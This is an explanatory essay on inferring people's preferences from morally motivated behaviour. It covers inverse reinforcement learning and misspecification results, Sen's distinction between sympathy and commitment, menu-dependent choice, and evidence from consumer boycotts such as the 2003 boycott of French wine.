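# Inferring Preferences from Behaviour Driven by Moral Values

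## How preferences are inferred from behaviour, and where self-interest comes in

Preference inference tries to work out what people want from what they do. Economists apply it to purchases and journeys, psychologists to choices in the laboratory, and computer scientists to recordings of people driving or comparing two answers from a chatbot. The results help predict behaviour, judge whether a policy leaves people better off, and give machines goals that their users would recognise as their own. Moral behaviour makes the inference harder. People boycott products they like, give money to strangers, turn down offers they consider unfair and follow rules to their own disadvantage. An analyst who assumes that everyone pursues their own benefit cannot explain these acts well.

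Economists infer preferences from choices, an approach called revealed preference. If a shopper could afford either tea or coffee and takes the tea, the economist records a preference for tea without needing to ask. Computer scientists use a more general version called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). It assumes that a person is trying to collect as much reward as possible, and uses their behaviour to infer their reward function, a rule that gives each situation or action a number. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, the Oxford computer scientists Skalse and Abate (2023) relate IRL to revealed preference, but note that most work on eliciting preferences concerns single decisions, while IRL deals with sequences in which each action changes the later options.

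Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 2000. The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) used 110 million trips from Google Maps to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on the learned reward improved route quality by 16–24%.

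People do not always take the option that is best by their own lights, so the learner needs a rule that connects rewards to choices, called a behavioural model. Most IRL algorithms use one of three. A person may choose perfectly; or choose the better option more often than the worse one, as in the Boltzmann model; or maximise reward plus a bonus for keeping their actions random (maximum causal entropy). The Boltzmann model has this formula:

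P(a) = exp(β × V(a)) / Σ exp(β × V(b)), where the sum runs over all the options b

V(a), the value of option a, is its immediate reward plus any later reward it leads to. β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0, the person is equally likely to choose any option. At β = 1, the person chooses an option worth one unit more than the only alternative 73% of the time, and one worth three units more 95% of the time.

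Economists arrived at the same formula from different assumptions. Rawat and Rust explain that in the economists' version, people choose perfectly, but the value of each option includes a random part that the person sees and the analyst does not. Early Bayesian work on IRL treated the randomness as mistakes. An analyst can't use the formula to distinguish mistakes from hidden reasons, including moral motives the analyst has left out.

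### Where self-interest enters

This formula does not assume self-interest. V can depend on a stranger's meals or a kept promise as easily as on the person's own income. IRL assumes that people maximise something but does not specify what. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, adopt the usual discounted sum of rewards but note that it is only one of many possible forms of utility. The assumption that people maximise their own benefit, which Amartya Sen criticised in economics, comes from the modeller's choices.

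Self-interest comes in most directly through the list of features. Many methods build the reward as a weighted sum of measurable features and learn only the weights. The maximum-entropy method adjusts those weights until the model's average for each feature equals the average in the person's behaviour. If the list holds only the person's own money, time and comfort, no set of weights can represent concern for anybody else. Such a list can look neutral. Suppose a driver takes a longer road to spare a village the noise. A model with only the features in the Google Maps example can represent the detour only as a liking for scenery or as indifference to distance.

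IRL may also treat other people as part of the environment. It models the world as a Markov decision process, in which one person acts and the world then moves to a new state with some probability. Everyone else's behaviour is included in those probabilities. Rawat and Rust give the example of chess, where the opponent's reply helps determine the next position. This does no harm in chess, but if a modeller treats a neighbour the same way, the neighbour's reaction becomes something to forecast, and doing the neighbour a favour makes sense only as a way to get one in return. The framework does not force this result, because a modeller can record what the neighbour gains and give it a weight, but the modeller has to choose to do so.

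The assumption of self-interest can enter even after the inference is over, when the analyst treats the learned reward as the person's welfare. Rawat and Rust count welfare judgements among the main uses of structural econometrics, the branch of economics that estimates preferences instead of only summarising behaviour. They cite a study of Danish car taxes that inferred what buyers want, then calculated that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol would make most citizens better off, judged by the preferences their choices reveal. But a person's own reward, r, which is what they themselves get out of an outcome, can differ from their effective reward, R, which is what their choices maximise. The two are the same for a buyer who thinks only of price and comfort, but they differ for one who buys a small car for the sake of the climate, and a welfare figure computed from R may then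 count that buyer's sacrifice as a gain.

### A choice about ten dollars

Suppose a person repeatedly faces the same choice: keep $10, or keep $6 while a stranger gets $4. The person gives 7 times in 10. Take a model in which only the person's own money counts, at one unit of reward per dollar. Giving is then worth 6 and keeping is worth 10, so

P(give) = exp(6β) / (exp(6β) + exp(10β)) = 1 / (1 + exp(4β))

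This probability is below one half for every positive β, and under 2% at β = 1. The closest the model can come to 7 in 10 is one half, at β = 0, where the person chooses at random. The economists' explanation of the formula does not change this, because its random terms average zero for both options. They can turn a single choice towards giving but cannot make giving the more common choice.

The person takes home $7.20 on average, less than the $8 a coin-flipper would get. If the modeller allows the weight on own money to be negative, a weight of about −0.21 per dollar (with β = 1) reproduces that average exactly. The learned reward then describes someone who dislikes money. For a new choice between pocketing $10 and throwing it away, it predicts that the person throws the money away about 89% of the time.

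Now add a weight w on the stranger's money. Giving is worth 6 + 4w, and

P(give) = 1 / (1 + exp(−4β(w − 1)))

This equals 0.7 when β(w − 1) is about 0.212, so w is about 1.21 if β = 1 and about 1.42 if β = 0.5. The choices determine only the product β(w − 1), so an analyst who assumes that people are noisier will infer more generosity from the same choices. In both cases w is above 1 because each dollar given up provides the stranger with exactly one dollar, so a person who gives more often than not must, in this model, value the stranger's dollar above their own. A bonus worth about $4.85 for the act of giving, whatever the stranger receives, would fit equally well at β = 1. Choices in which each dollar given up provides the stranger with more or less than a dollar would rule out some of these explanations.

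A small sample leaves it quite plausible that the person is choosing at random. With seven gifts in ten choices, the best model with w makes the record only 2.3 times as likely as coin-flipping does. With seventy gifts in a hundred choices, the factor is about 3,700. But repeating this one choice, however many times, cannot distinguish regard for the stranger from dislike of money, because both explanations reproduce the 70% exactly.

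An analyst can misread the moral behaviour here in three ways. The analyst may treat it as noise, so that β drops towards zero and the gifts look random. The analyst may treat it as a taste, as if the person disliked money or enjoyed giving it away the way other people enjoy coffee. Or the analyst may treat it as an error to be corrected. Correcting errors is a reasonable aim in itself. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis infer preferences from imperfect behaviour in order to find a policy (a rule for acting) that does better than the person did, judged by the person's own preferences, and they found such policies in their experiments. Such a policy is useful if the inferred preferences are right. But if the modeller assumes from the start that only the person's own money counts, every gift is treated as a $4 mistake, and the "improved" policy keeps the $10 each time, for an average gain of $2.80 a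 round that the person never wanted.

Developers face the same modelling choice when they train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which fits a reward function to people's comparisons of a model's outputs. They usually use the Boltzmann formula with one fixed β for the overall noisiness of the feedback. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes varying β so that comparisons distorted by cognitive bias count for less. Whether this helps or harms moral judgements depends on what the designer classes as bias. If the designer defines bias carelessly, a rater who rejects the more convenient answer on principle could end up with a low β.

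### How far a wrong model distorts the learned reward

One might hope that enough observation would show which reading is right. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that observation alone cannot. They split a person into a reward function and a planner, meaning whatever procedure turns the reward into action, biases included. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Take a person who always gives. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three degenerate explanations that fit any behaviour perfectly, and in this case they come close to the three misreadings:

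- The person has no preferences at all, and the planner produces giving regardless.
- The planner picks whatever pays most at once, and the reward is for the act of giving itself.
- The planner always picks the worst option, and the reward function penalises giving.

Watching the person in more situations does not necessarily help. A preference for simple explanations does not help either, because the degenerate explanations are among the simplest, and any sensible explanation has a mirror image of similar complexity in which both the planner and the reward are reversed. The argument about simplicity is semi-formal, because complexity depends on the programming language used to measure it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions", which no amount of behaviour can supply.

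Every working method makes some assumption of this sort, such as the Boltzmann model. The practical question is how wrong the assumption can be before the answer becomes unreliable. Misspecification is a mismatch between the learner's model of how people choose and how they actually choose. The learner looks for a reward that would produce the observed behaviour if the model were true. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that when the model is false, that reward is still well defined but need not be the person's own. How much this matters depends on the use. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate note that inferring the wrong motives is acceptable when the goal is only to imitate someone, but not when it is to understand them.

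Skalse and Abate (2022) gave the first systematic answers in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They asked when the learned reward would have the same best policies as the true reward, and when it would rank all policies the same way. The assumption of perfect choice tolerates no misspecification in either case. The Boltzmann model gets the best policies right for anyone who takes every action at least occasionally and the best action most often. For the full ranking, it tolerates only a wrong β.

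A wrong β is harmless if the scale of the reward function is free to change. Choices depend on β times the reward, so a wrong β only multiplies the whole reward function by a positive constant, as *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also observes. This doesn't change any ranking. In the $10 example, a wrong β moved w from 1.21 to 1.42 because the example fixed the scale by setting own money at one unit per dollar, so the error changed w instead.

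A person who usually does what is best by their effective reward R meets the condition of the result about best policies, however unselfish R may be, provided that R is among the reward functions the learner may consider. But best policies do not show how much a person would give up for someone else, which can be learned only from how they rank options they seldom take. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) reports the same limit for people who are still learning to act well. If the analyst knows only that a person's average regret shrinks over time, behaviour reveals the preferred action in each situation but nothing general about the other actions.

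Skalse and Abate also found in 2022 that none of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount rate (how much less a later reward counts than an earlier one) or a wrong account of how actions lead to outcomes. That result required exact agreement, and they supposed that a small error in either would leave the learned reward close to the true one. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, for identical rankings of policies, to 1. They found that if the assumed discount rate is even slightly wrong, the learned reward is not guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the true one, and at that distance two reward functions have almost nothing to do with each other. The same holds for small errors in the account of how actions lead to outcomes. When a modeller includes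 other people in the environment, their reactions are part of that account, so slightly misjudging how they will respond is enough to lose the guarantee.

Another theorem in the 2024 paper covers small deviations of any kind in the observed behaviour. It shows that no continuous behavioural model, including the Boltzmann model, can guarantee that such deviations lead to only small errors in the inferred reward. The $10 choice illustrates why. With β = 1, a person with w = 1.01 gives 51% of the time and a person with w = 0.99 gives 49% of the time. They behave almost identically, but their rankings are opposite, so the distance between them is the maximum the measure allows. The example also suggests some caution about the theorem. By either person's own standards, the wrong choice costs about four cents, and the measure doesn't reflect how small this loss is because it depends only on rankings.

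Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more hopeful. They too can construct tiny deviations that ruin the inference, but only adversarially, by altering the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset. They also prove a bound under a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, the condition requires that an action which becomes less appealing as some reward rises does not become more appealing again as that reward rises further. When it holds, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most a constant times the gap between the assumed and the real behaviour, so a better model of people gives a tighter limit on the error. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that breaks the condition, but small modelling errors led to small reward errors in their simulations and with real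 people playing a lunar-landing game. Skalse and Abate object that the condition is opaque, that the proof assumes a single best-fitting reward function, which most real problems lack, and that two rewards can have similar parameters but opposite rankings. These objections are sound and limit what the bound guarantees, but they do not apply to the experiments, which suggest that the worst cases are uncommon when the modelling error is small.

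In simulations for *Human irrationality* (2021), a learner that always assumed a Boltzmann chooser did far worse than one that knew the person's actual bias, and this gap was much larger than the differences between biases. In one case, a short-sighted person walks to a poor reward nearby because the better one lies beyond their planning horizon, and the first learner infers that the two rewards are worth about the same. An analyst who knows about this planning fault can correct for it. But a gift to a stranger need not involve any fault, so a more accurate theory of human error would not help an analyst interpret it.

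Skalse and Abate suggest that some of their negative results might be weaker if the learner considered a smaller set of reward functions, because there would be fewer wrong ones to confuse with the right one. They add that the set must contain the true reward. If every reward function in the set depends only on the person's own money, the set leaves out the true reward of anyone who cares what happens to the stranger.

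## Self-interest, sympathy and commitment

A model that gives weight to the stranger's money can reproduce the gifts in the $10 example, but it doesn't explain why the person gives. The giver may feel better when the stranger does well, or may feel no better and give because it seems right. *Rational Fools* (Sen, 1977) distinguished these motives and argued that the standard theory of rational choice could not accommodate the second.

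Sen gives the example of someone who learns that a government tortures its prisoners. If the knowledge makes the person sick, they feel sympathy in Sen's sense. If it does not make them personally worse off, but they think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, they show commitment. A purely self-interested person would act only if the torture threatened them too or they stood to gain by acting.

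Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, define the motives as follows:

- Self-interest: the person aims to maximise their own welfare, and that welfare depends only on the goods they themselves enjoy.
- Sympathy: the person's own welfare rises or falls with how other people are doing.
- Commitment: the person's motive has nothing to do with their own welfare, however broadly one defines it.

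In 1977, Sen defined commitment more narrowly, as a person choosing an act that they believe will bring them less welfare than another available act. He added a clause for cases in which duty and advantage coincide. For example, an honest shopkeeper who gives the right change may also be doing what is best for business. The act still counts as commitment if the shopkeeper would give the right change in at least some situation where cheating paid better.

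In the $10 example, sympathy and commitment can lead to the same behaviour but affect the giver's welfare differently. The weight w on the stranger's money can be written as w = s + c, where s is how much the giver's own welfare rises when the stranger gets a dollar, and c is the remaining weight. The giver's welfare is 10 after keeping the money and 6 + 4s after giving, but the choice depends on 6 + 4(s + c). With w = 1.21, a giver moved wholly by sympathy and one moved wholly by commitment both give 7 times in 10, but the first gains the equivalent of $0.84 from each gift and the second loses $4.

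### From choice to welfare

Sen used commitment to attack the practice of reading people's welfare off their choices. His argument has this form:

1. A person's choices show what they act on.
2. People sometimes act on commitment.
3. Acting on commitment can leave a person worse off than another available act would have done.
4. So an analyst cannot read a person's welfare off their choices.

Choices reveal people's preferences only if the analyst also knows their beliefs. Someone who donates to a fraudulent charity, believing it to be genuine, does not prefer to enrich the fraudster. Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, rejects revealed preference theory as completely untenable, largely because choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. People may also have to choose before they have made up their minds, which Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*,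 calls "decisional inescapability". Their choices may then reflect a deadline more than a judgement.

A considered choice does at least show which option the person ranked highest, given their beliefs, but it doesn't show why. This limit supports Sen's argument, because if choices also revealed people's motives, an analyst could set aside the choices made from commitment and infer welfare from the rest.

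*On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy* (Peacock, 2019) points out that a person can expect to benefit from an act without doing it for the sake of the benefit. Defenders of self-interest deny that anyone acts on commitment, because even a protester who risks prison gets something out of protesting, if only a clear conscience. But a protester who wanted only relief from distress could stop reading the news instead. A defender might reply that the protest itself proves some hidden satisfaction, but then no behaviour could ever count against the view, and it could not be used to predict anything.

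Sen also cited studies of worker motivation in Japan, which standard economic models explain badly. Boycotts of products that people like are another plausible example of commitment. The philosophers Philip Pettit and Daniel Hausman dispute other parts of Sen's critique, but according to Peter and Schmid, both agree that commitment is important and that economists have neglected it. Finding out how often people act on commitment requires experiments.

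The premise that commitment can leave the actor worse off is true by definition on Sen's 1977 account. *Rational Fools* defined committed acts as ones that the person expects to be worse for them, at least in some possible circumstances. *Rational Choice Theory, Commitment, and Toward a Rational Basis for Quitting Smoking* observes that the gap between choice and welfare then follows from the definition, provided that anyone ever acts on commitment.

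The premise has more content on Peacock's account. He distinguishes commitment by the reason for the act, not by its expected effect on welfare. Suppose a woman has promised to visit a friend in hospital and also expects to enjoy the visit. Her expected enjoyment does not settle whether she acts from sympathy or commitment. If she goes because she promised, she acts from commitment, even if the visit is the most pleasant thing she could do that day. The premise is then the empirical claim that people who act for reasons unrelated to their own welfare will sometimes be worse off as a result, which is hard to deny.

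One can still avoid the conclusion by defining welfare as getting what one prefers, as economists usually do for consumer welfare. The protester in prison is then better off than she would have been at home, simply because she chose to protest. This definition keeps welfare tied to choice but gives up the ordinary meaning of welfare, which is how well a person's life goes for them. It also makes welfare figures less useful, since the people who rely on them usually want to know how well people's lives are going.

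Despite this argument, choices can still be evidence of welfare. Moral principles seldom affect which shoes someone buys, so a pair they chose freely is probably good for them. The inference becomes unreliable when moral reasons are likely to matter, and we cannot tell from the choices alone when that is the case.

Even people who act from sympathy may not choose what is best for their own welfare. Sen called action from sympathy "egoistic", because the sympathetic person is pleased at others' pleasure and pained by their pain. In Peacock's reading, this does not mean that such a person aims to maximise their own welfare. A man who spends an evening with a lonely neighbour may feel better for it, though a concert would have pleased him more. If he still chooses the neighbour, he gives the neighbour's good more weight in his choice than it has in his own welfare, although he may not be acting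 on any principle.

Peacock also separates sympathy as a feeling from sympathy as a motive for action, and treats the feeling as more basic. A person can feel glad that a stranger has eaten without having done anything about it. This suggests that we could estimate s without relying on choices, by having somebody else pay the stranger $4 and checking whether the giver's mood improves. It should improve for a sympathetic giver and stay the same for one moved only by commitment. Mood is an imperfect measure because people respond to what they believe has happened. On Peacock's reading of Sen, a happy feeling that rests on a false belief does not count as sympathy.

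### Whose goals a committed person pursues

In 1985 Sen extended his critique, arguing that commitment can separate people's choices from their own goals as well as from their welfare. Pettit examined this claim in 2005 by dividing commitment into two kinds. In goal-modifying commitment, moral concern changes my goals. I come to want the torture to stop, and I act on that goal although it doesn't benefit me. In goal-displacing commitment, I act on goals that are not mine.

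Sen's later book *The Idea of Justice* (2009) contains an example of the second kind. A passenger in a window seat is enjoying the sunshine. The man in the next seat asks her to lower the shade so that he can see his screen to play a computer game. She thinks the game is silly and that he would do better to read the news, but she lowers the shade. Sen thinks she is letting the man pursue his goal, even though this hinders her own, rather than adopting his goal herself.

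Pettit accepts that commitment can modify goals but denies that it can displace them, because people who act intentionally are trying to bring something about, given what they believe. If the passenger lowers the shade on purpose, she must have some goal of her own, such as obliging her neighbour or being polite. Cudd, in *Commitment as Motivation*, turns this into a dilemma. If the motive comes from outside the agent, the act does not express her agency, and if it comes from inside, the commitment has not displaced her goals. Cudd responds by broadening the theory of agency to make room for Sen's view of commitment.

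Sen (2005), in *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, argues that people can follow rules that take them beyond pursuing their own goals, even when those goals are already unselfish. He grants that an economist can write down a goal that would produce the same behaviour, so that a person following such a rule acts "as if" she were pursuing that goal. But she need not actually have that goal. She may instead accept a limit on how far she pursues her own goals when other people have goals too.

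Schmid (2009), in *Beyond self-goal choice*, also defends Sen's claim, arguing that it makes sense for joint action. When two people carry a piano upstairs, they share the goal of getting it there, and neither pursues it as a private project. Pettit could answer that each still has the goal of doing their part. His objection is difficult to defeat as a point about what the word "intentional" means, because some description of the agent's goal will nearly always fit.

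How we describe the passenger's behaviour still affects what we should expect her to do next. If she had adopted the goal of helping the man enjoy his game, she would lower the shade before he asked and perhaps lend him her charger. If her goal is to go along with reasonable requests, she will wait until he asks, and will do the same for someone who wants to sleep. These are different reward functions, and observations from a single flight may not be enough to distinguish them.

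A reward function can therefore easily represent goal-modifying commitment, by giving weight to the end of torture or to the stranger's meals. Whether it can represent goal-displacing commitment is disputed. With a suitable feature, such as whether somebody has asked, it can reproduce the passenger's behaviour. Pettit's view implies that the function then describes one of her goals, whereas on Sen's view it describes only an "as if" goal. A machine that treated this "as if" goal as her actual goal might look for neighbours whose requests she could grant. Some economists include rule-following in the preferences themselves and call such preferences Kantian.

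### Preference as an overall ranking

Much of the disagreement is about what "preference" means. Sen thought that saying a person prefers x to y usually means that they believe they would be better off with x. In this sense, someone who protests even though she expects to suffer for it acts against her preferences. In *Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference*, Hausman (2005) shares Sen's dislike of revealed preference theory but wants economists to use a single concept of preference, whereas Sen would let them use several.

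For Hausman, a preference is a person's overall judgement of how one option compares with another, given everything they think is relevant to the choice. Moral reasons count in this judgement, along with tastes and expected benefits. The protester prefers to protest because her objection to torture outweighs her fear of prison. Her commitment helps determine her preferences, so acting on it does not mean choosing against them. This is why Hausman, unlike Sen, thinks that the theory of rational choice can accommodate committed action.

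Treating preference as an overall ranking makes it possible to infer preference from choice. If an analyst knows what a person believes and what options they have, and the person has thought the matter through, the choice is good evidence of the ranking. Effective reward, R, is the same idea in numerical form. A modeller who treats R this way can include the stranger's money, a promise or a rule without deciding whether any of them benefits the person.

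For the same reason, the analyst still cannot infer welfare. An analyst who has learned R perfectly for the giver with w = 1.21 knows that the giver prefers to give, but not whether each gift adds $0.84 to the giver's welfare or takes away $4. That depends on how w divides into s and c, and R contains only their sum. Sen had warned in 1973 against inferring from what people choose that the choice was good for them.

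Hausman's proposal uses a single ranking, which hides the difference between a taste and a principle. He recognises this and asks for a separate analysis of the factors that determine preferences. That analysis would have to draw Sen's distinctions again, so he and Sen disagree partly about where those distinctions belong. Hausman's usage is more convenient for preference inference, because the methods already estimate an overall ranking and the danger is in calling that ranking something else.

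Some philosophers of economics have criticised Hausman's account. *What Preferences Really Are* (2022) argues that preferences in economics are not overall judgements of this kind, and that economists do not need an explicit definition of them. Hausman has defended his position against this and other objections. If the critics are right, the theory of choice may work without his definition, but it would not follow that a person's preference ranking measures their welfare. It is a separate question whether a machine should serve people's welfare or their values when the two differ.

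### The guest who leaves the last apple

An overall ranking is useful to a learner only if it stays the same from one choice to the next. In his presidential address to the Econometric Society, which appeared in print in 1993, Sen gave an example in which good manners seem to upset it. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, put the example into symbols. A dinner guest can take the last apple in the basket (y) or take nothing (x). She takes nothing, out of politeness. If the basket had held a second apple (z), she would have taken y. Writing C for what she chooses from a set of options, we have

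C({x, y}) = {x} and C({x, y, z}) = {y}

Her choice depends on the menu, which violates a standard consistency condition. If an option is best in a large set, it should still be best in a smaller set that contains it. No fixed values for the options can explain her behaviour as perfect choice, because x would have to be worth more than y in the small menu and less than y in the large one.

The Boltzmann model has the same problem in a less obvious form. It implies that the odds between two options depend only on their values, whatever else is on offer. Suppose the guest takes nothing 90% of the time when one apple is left, and takes an apple 90% of the time when there are two. If the model assigns every apple the same value and gives equal weight to both situations, the best fit predicts that she takes an apple 41% of the time from the first basket and 59% of the time from the second, which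 is close to chance even though her behaviour is very regular.

Redescribing the options makes the guest's choices consistent. "Taking the last apple" and "taking one of two apples" become separate options with separate values. She prefers taking one of two apples to taking nothing, and taking nothing to taking the last apple. In inverse reinforcement learning, the modeller would separate the options by adding a feature for how many apples remain.

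The description may also have to include who does the choosing. Sen gives the example of a guest at a garden party who would be delighted if the host steered him to the most comfortable chair but will not rush to take it himself. He ends up in the same chair either way, so a reward function must score actions as well as final situations to represent his preference.

Some menu dependence comes from what a person learns from the menu, rather than from manners. In another of Sen's examples, which Bossert and Suzumura also discuss, a person accepts an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance but stays at home when the acquaintance offers tea or cocaine. Suppose staying at home is worth 0 to her, tea in a house without cocaine is worth 2, and tea in a house with cocaine is worth −3. She will accept an invitation to tea as long as she thinks the chance that the house has cocaine is below 40%.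 The offer of cocaine raises that chance to 100%, so she stays at home even though her values have not changed.

An analyst can separate the two explanations by giving the person the information in advance. If she already knew that the host kept cocaine, its appearance on the menu should not affect whether she goes for tea. The dinner guest would leave the last apple even if she knew everything about the apples and the host, because adding a second apple changes only what is polite.

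Redescription goes too far if a modeller may treat each option as new whenever the menu or the occasion changes, because then no choice can contradict another. If the reward is 1 for whatever the person did on each occasion and 0 for everything else, any behaviour maximises it. Such a reward function fits every past choice but can't predict future ones, and it resembles the degenerate explanations described by Armstrong and Mindermann.

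Bossert and Suzumura offer a more disciplined method. They leave the options as they are and list the choices that a norm forbids, such as taking y from the menu {x, y}. They then require a single ranking to explain every choice among the options that the norm permits. A ranking that puts apples above nothing explains the dinner guest's choices, because the norm rules out taking the last apple.

This version is falsifiable. Suppose the norm forbids taking the last piece of fruit and nothing else. The guest takes the apple when offered an apple, a pear and an orange, but takes the pear when offered only an apple and a pear. The norm allowed her to take either fruit both times, so it cannot explain the reversal, and no single ranking can either.

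But Bossert and Suzumura place almost no restriction on what the list of forbidden choices may contain. An analyst who wrote the list after seeing the behaviour could include every option the person passed over, and the method would again explain anything. The analyst therefore has to establish the norm, or the new description, from other evidence before looking at the choices it will explain. That evidence could include people's own accounts of the rule and their disapproval of others who break it.

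The description should also use facts that an observer can check without knowing what the person chose. "One apple left" is such a fact, but "taking the apple would be wrong" is not, because the analyst could apply it to any apple that the guest refused. A distinction should also predict choices in other situations, since otherwise it only relabels past choices. If the guest cares about leaving something for others, she should leave the last bread roll too, and she should take the last apple once the host mentions that there is another bowl in the kitchen.

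## What a boycott reveals about the person who joins it

A boycott is a refusal to buy something in protest at how a company or government behaves. *Consumer Boycotts* (Chavis and Leslie, 2006) cites survey evidence from a 2003 article by John and Klein that 18% of Americans take part in boycotts, even though a self-interested shopper would leave the sacrifice to others. Losing one customer barely affects a company with a million, and people who keep buying the product share in whatever the boycott achieves.

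### Why one shopper might bother

Voting raises the same problem. One vote almost never decides a national election, and citizens live under the winner's policies whether or not they voted. Chavis and Leslie point out that the free-rider argument predicts zero turnout, which is clearly wrong. Steelman, in *The Paradox of Voting*, advises people to vote if they enjoy it but says they have no duty to, because one vote will almost certainly not affect anyone else's well-being. He thinks an hour of volunteering would probably do more good.

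Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan respond that a voter who cares about other people should multiply the small chance of deciding the election by the benefit to everyone the result affects. In a larger electorate the chance is smaller but more people stand to benefit, so the product need not shrink.

The same reasoning applies to a boycott. Suppose a shopper has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding whether a firm improves its factories, and that a million workers would each gain $10 if it did. Her altruism weight, λ, is 0.1, so a dollar for a worker counts as much in her choices as ten cents for herself. Taking part is then worth

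(1 / 1,000,000) × 1,000,000 × $10 × 0.1 = $1

She would pay up to a dollar to join. A self-interested worker at one of the factories, who cares only about their own $10, would pay at most a thousandth of a cent.

Her generosity is modest. The workers' expected gain is $10, so she pays at most ten cents for each dollar they can expect. She would not give a worker a dollar of her own, since the worker's gain would be worth only ten cents to her. For the same reason, she would usually keep the whole $10 in the earlier choice. A person can therefore join boycotts and refuse to give money to strangers without being inconsistent.

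The result depends heavily on the assumed chance of one in a million. That figure is reasonable if nobody knows how many customers the firm must lose before it gives in, and every number up to a million seems equally likely. If the boycott is obviously too small, her chance might be one in a billion, which makes taking part worth a tenth of a cent. Her chance is also close to zero if so many people have joined that the firm will give in anyway. Altruism of this kind can explain why people join boycotts whose outcome is uncertain, but not why they join hopeless ones.

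A shopper's decision depends on the chance she believes she has of affecting the outcome, and John and Klein suggest that people may overestimate how effective they are or how many others agree with them. A shopper with an altruism weight of only 0.01 who believes her chance is one in 100,000 will also pay a dollar. Her purchases reveal only the product of her altruism and her estimated chance. An analyst who assumes she believes the realistic chance of one in a million would conclude that she is ten times as altruistic as she is.

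Other buyers also dilute her effect. When she stops buying, the price falls slightly, and the lower price leads other people to buy more. Kaufmann, Andre and Kőszegi (2024), in *Understanding Markets with Socially Responsible Consumers*, modelled markets whose consumers care about climate change and other side effects of what they buy. They found that the market's response cancels a meaningful part of one person's effort, however small that person is relative to the market. In a textbook model of supply and demand, one shopper who buys one unit less reduces total sales by

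s / (s + d) units

Here s is the percentage by which sellers increase supply when the price rises by 1%, and d is the percentage by which buyers cut back. If s and d are equal, other buyers buy half of what she gives up. This halves her chance of tipping the firm's decision, so taking part is worth 50 cents instead of a dollar.

Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that this dampening weakens the motive for restraint, even for people who give the harm as much weight as a social planner would. They also found that consumers expect some dampening on average, but many do not anticipate it. In a market with a single good, consumers who overlook dampening behave more responsibly than those who understand it, so an analyst could easily mistake the oversight for stronger moral concern.

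Shops can reverse a boycott's effect on sales. In 2014 American consumers began to avoid toothpaste containing microbeads, tiny plastic particles that pass through sewage filters into rivers and lakes. Doremus, Hamilton and Richards (2018), in *Private Politics and Market Mediation*, studied supermarket sales in ten states whose legislators had proposed bans. Demand for the affected toothpastes fell abruptly when Google searches for "microbeads" peaked. The remaining demand was more sensitive to price, which gave supermarkets a reason to offer discounts, and sales of microbead toothpaste rose by 3 to 6 percentage points over the next four weeks. An analyst who saw only the later sales totals would have concluded that consumers did not mind the microbeads.

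### The boycott of French wine

The best-studied consumer boycott began in February 2003, when France was opposing the American plan to invade Iraq. Politicians and broadcasters called on Americans to stop buying French wine. The winemakers had no part in French foreign policy, and a shopper who bought an Australian bottle instead had little chance of influencing it. But the shopper also gave up little, because other countries produce similar wines.

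Chavis and Leslie used weekly checkout records from December 2001 to November 2003, covering supermarkets and other general stores in Boston, Houston, Los Angeles and San Diego. The records included the price, quantity and origin of each wine but left out sales at restaurants and specialist wine shops. French wine made up 4% of revenue.

Their first method compared sales of French wines with sales of all other wines, in the eight weeks after the war began and in the same weeks a year earlier. They attributed any extra fall in French sales to the boycott. The basic comparison gave a fall of about 9%, and variants gave falls of 5% to 17%. The 5% figure came from the variant that allowed wines from each region to follow their own long-term trend.

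The second method let the strength of the boycott vary from week to week. Chavis and Leslie counted articles about it in three national newspapers and assumed that the effect of each article fades gradually:

N(this week) = new articles + 0.86 × N(last week)

They estimated the 0.86 from the sales data, and it implies that an article loses half its effect after four or five weeks. Each unit of N lowered French wine sales by about 2.4%. The model also allowed for holidays and separate regional trends. To find the total effect, they calculated what sales would have been if there had been no articles.

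They summarise the result as sales 13% lower over six months and 26% lower in the worst week, about nine weeks after the first reports. These are percentages of the depressed sales, so sales would have been 13% and 26% higher without the boycott. Measured in the usual way, as a percentage of sales without a boycott, the falls are about 12% and 21%.

Ashenfelter, Ciccarella and Shatz (2007), in *French Wine and the U.S. Boycott of 2003*, deny that the boycott reduced sales. They used supermarket data from across the country, in four-week periods, for nearly 4,700 brands. French wine's share of wine revenue fell from 3.11% in the sixteen weeks before late January 2003 to 2.55% between then and mid-May. But the earlier weeks included Christmas and New Year, when Americans buy more French wine, and the French share had already been shrinking for over a year. After allowing for both patterns,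 they estimated that the boycott changed the share by −0.007 percentage points, with a margin of error of about a quarter of a point either way.

Ashenfelter and colleagues' choice of dates matters. When they counted only the eight weeks after the war began, French wine's share was 0.3 points below what the season and the trend would predict, a statistically significant gap. They suggest that opponents of the war had bought extra French wine in February and therefore needed less in April. Purchases in February were unusually high, though the evidence for this is weaker than for the later fall. In their data on individual brands, the eight-week effect was not significant once they allowed for trends and holidays.

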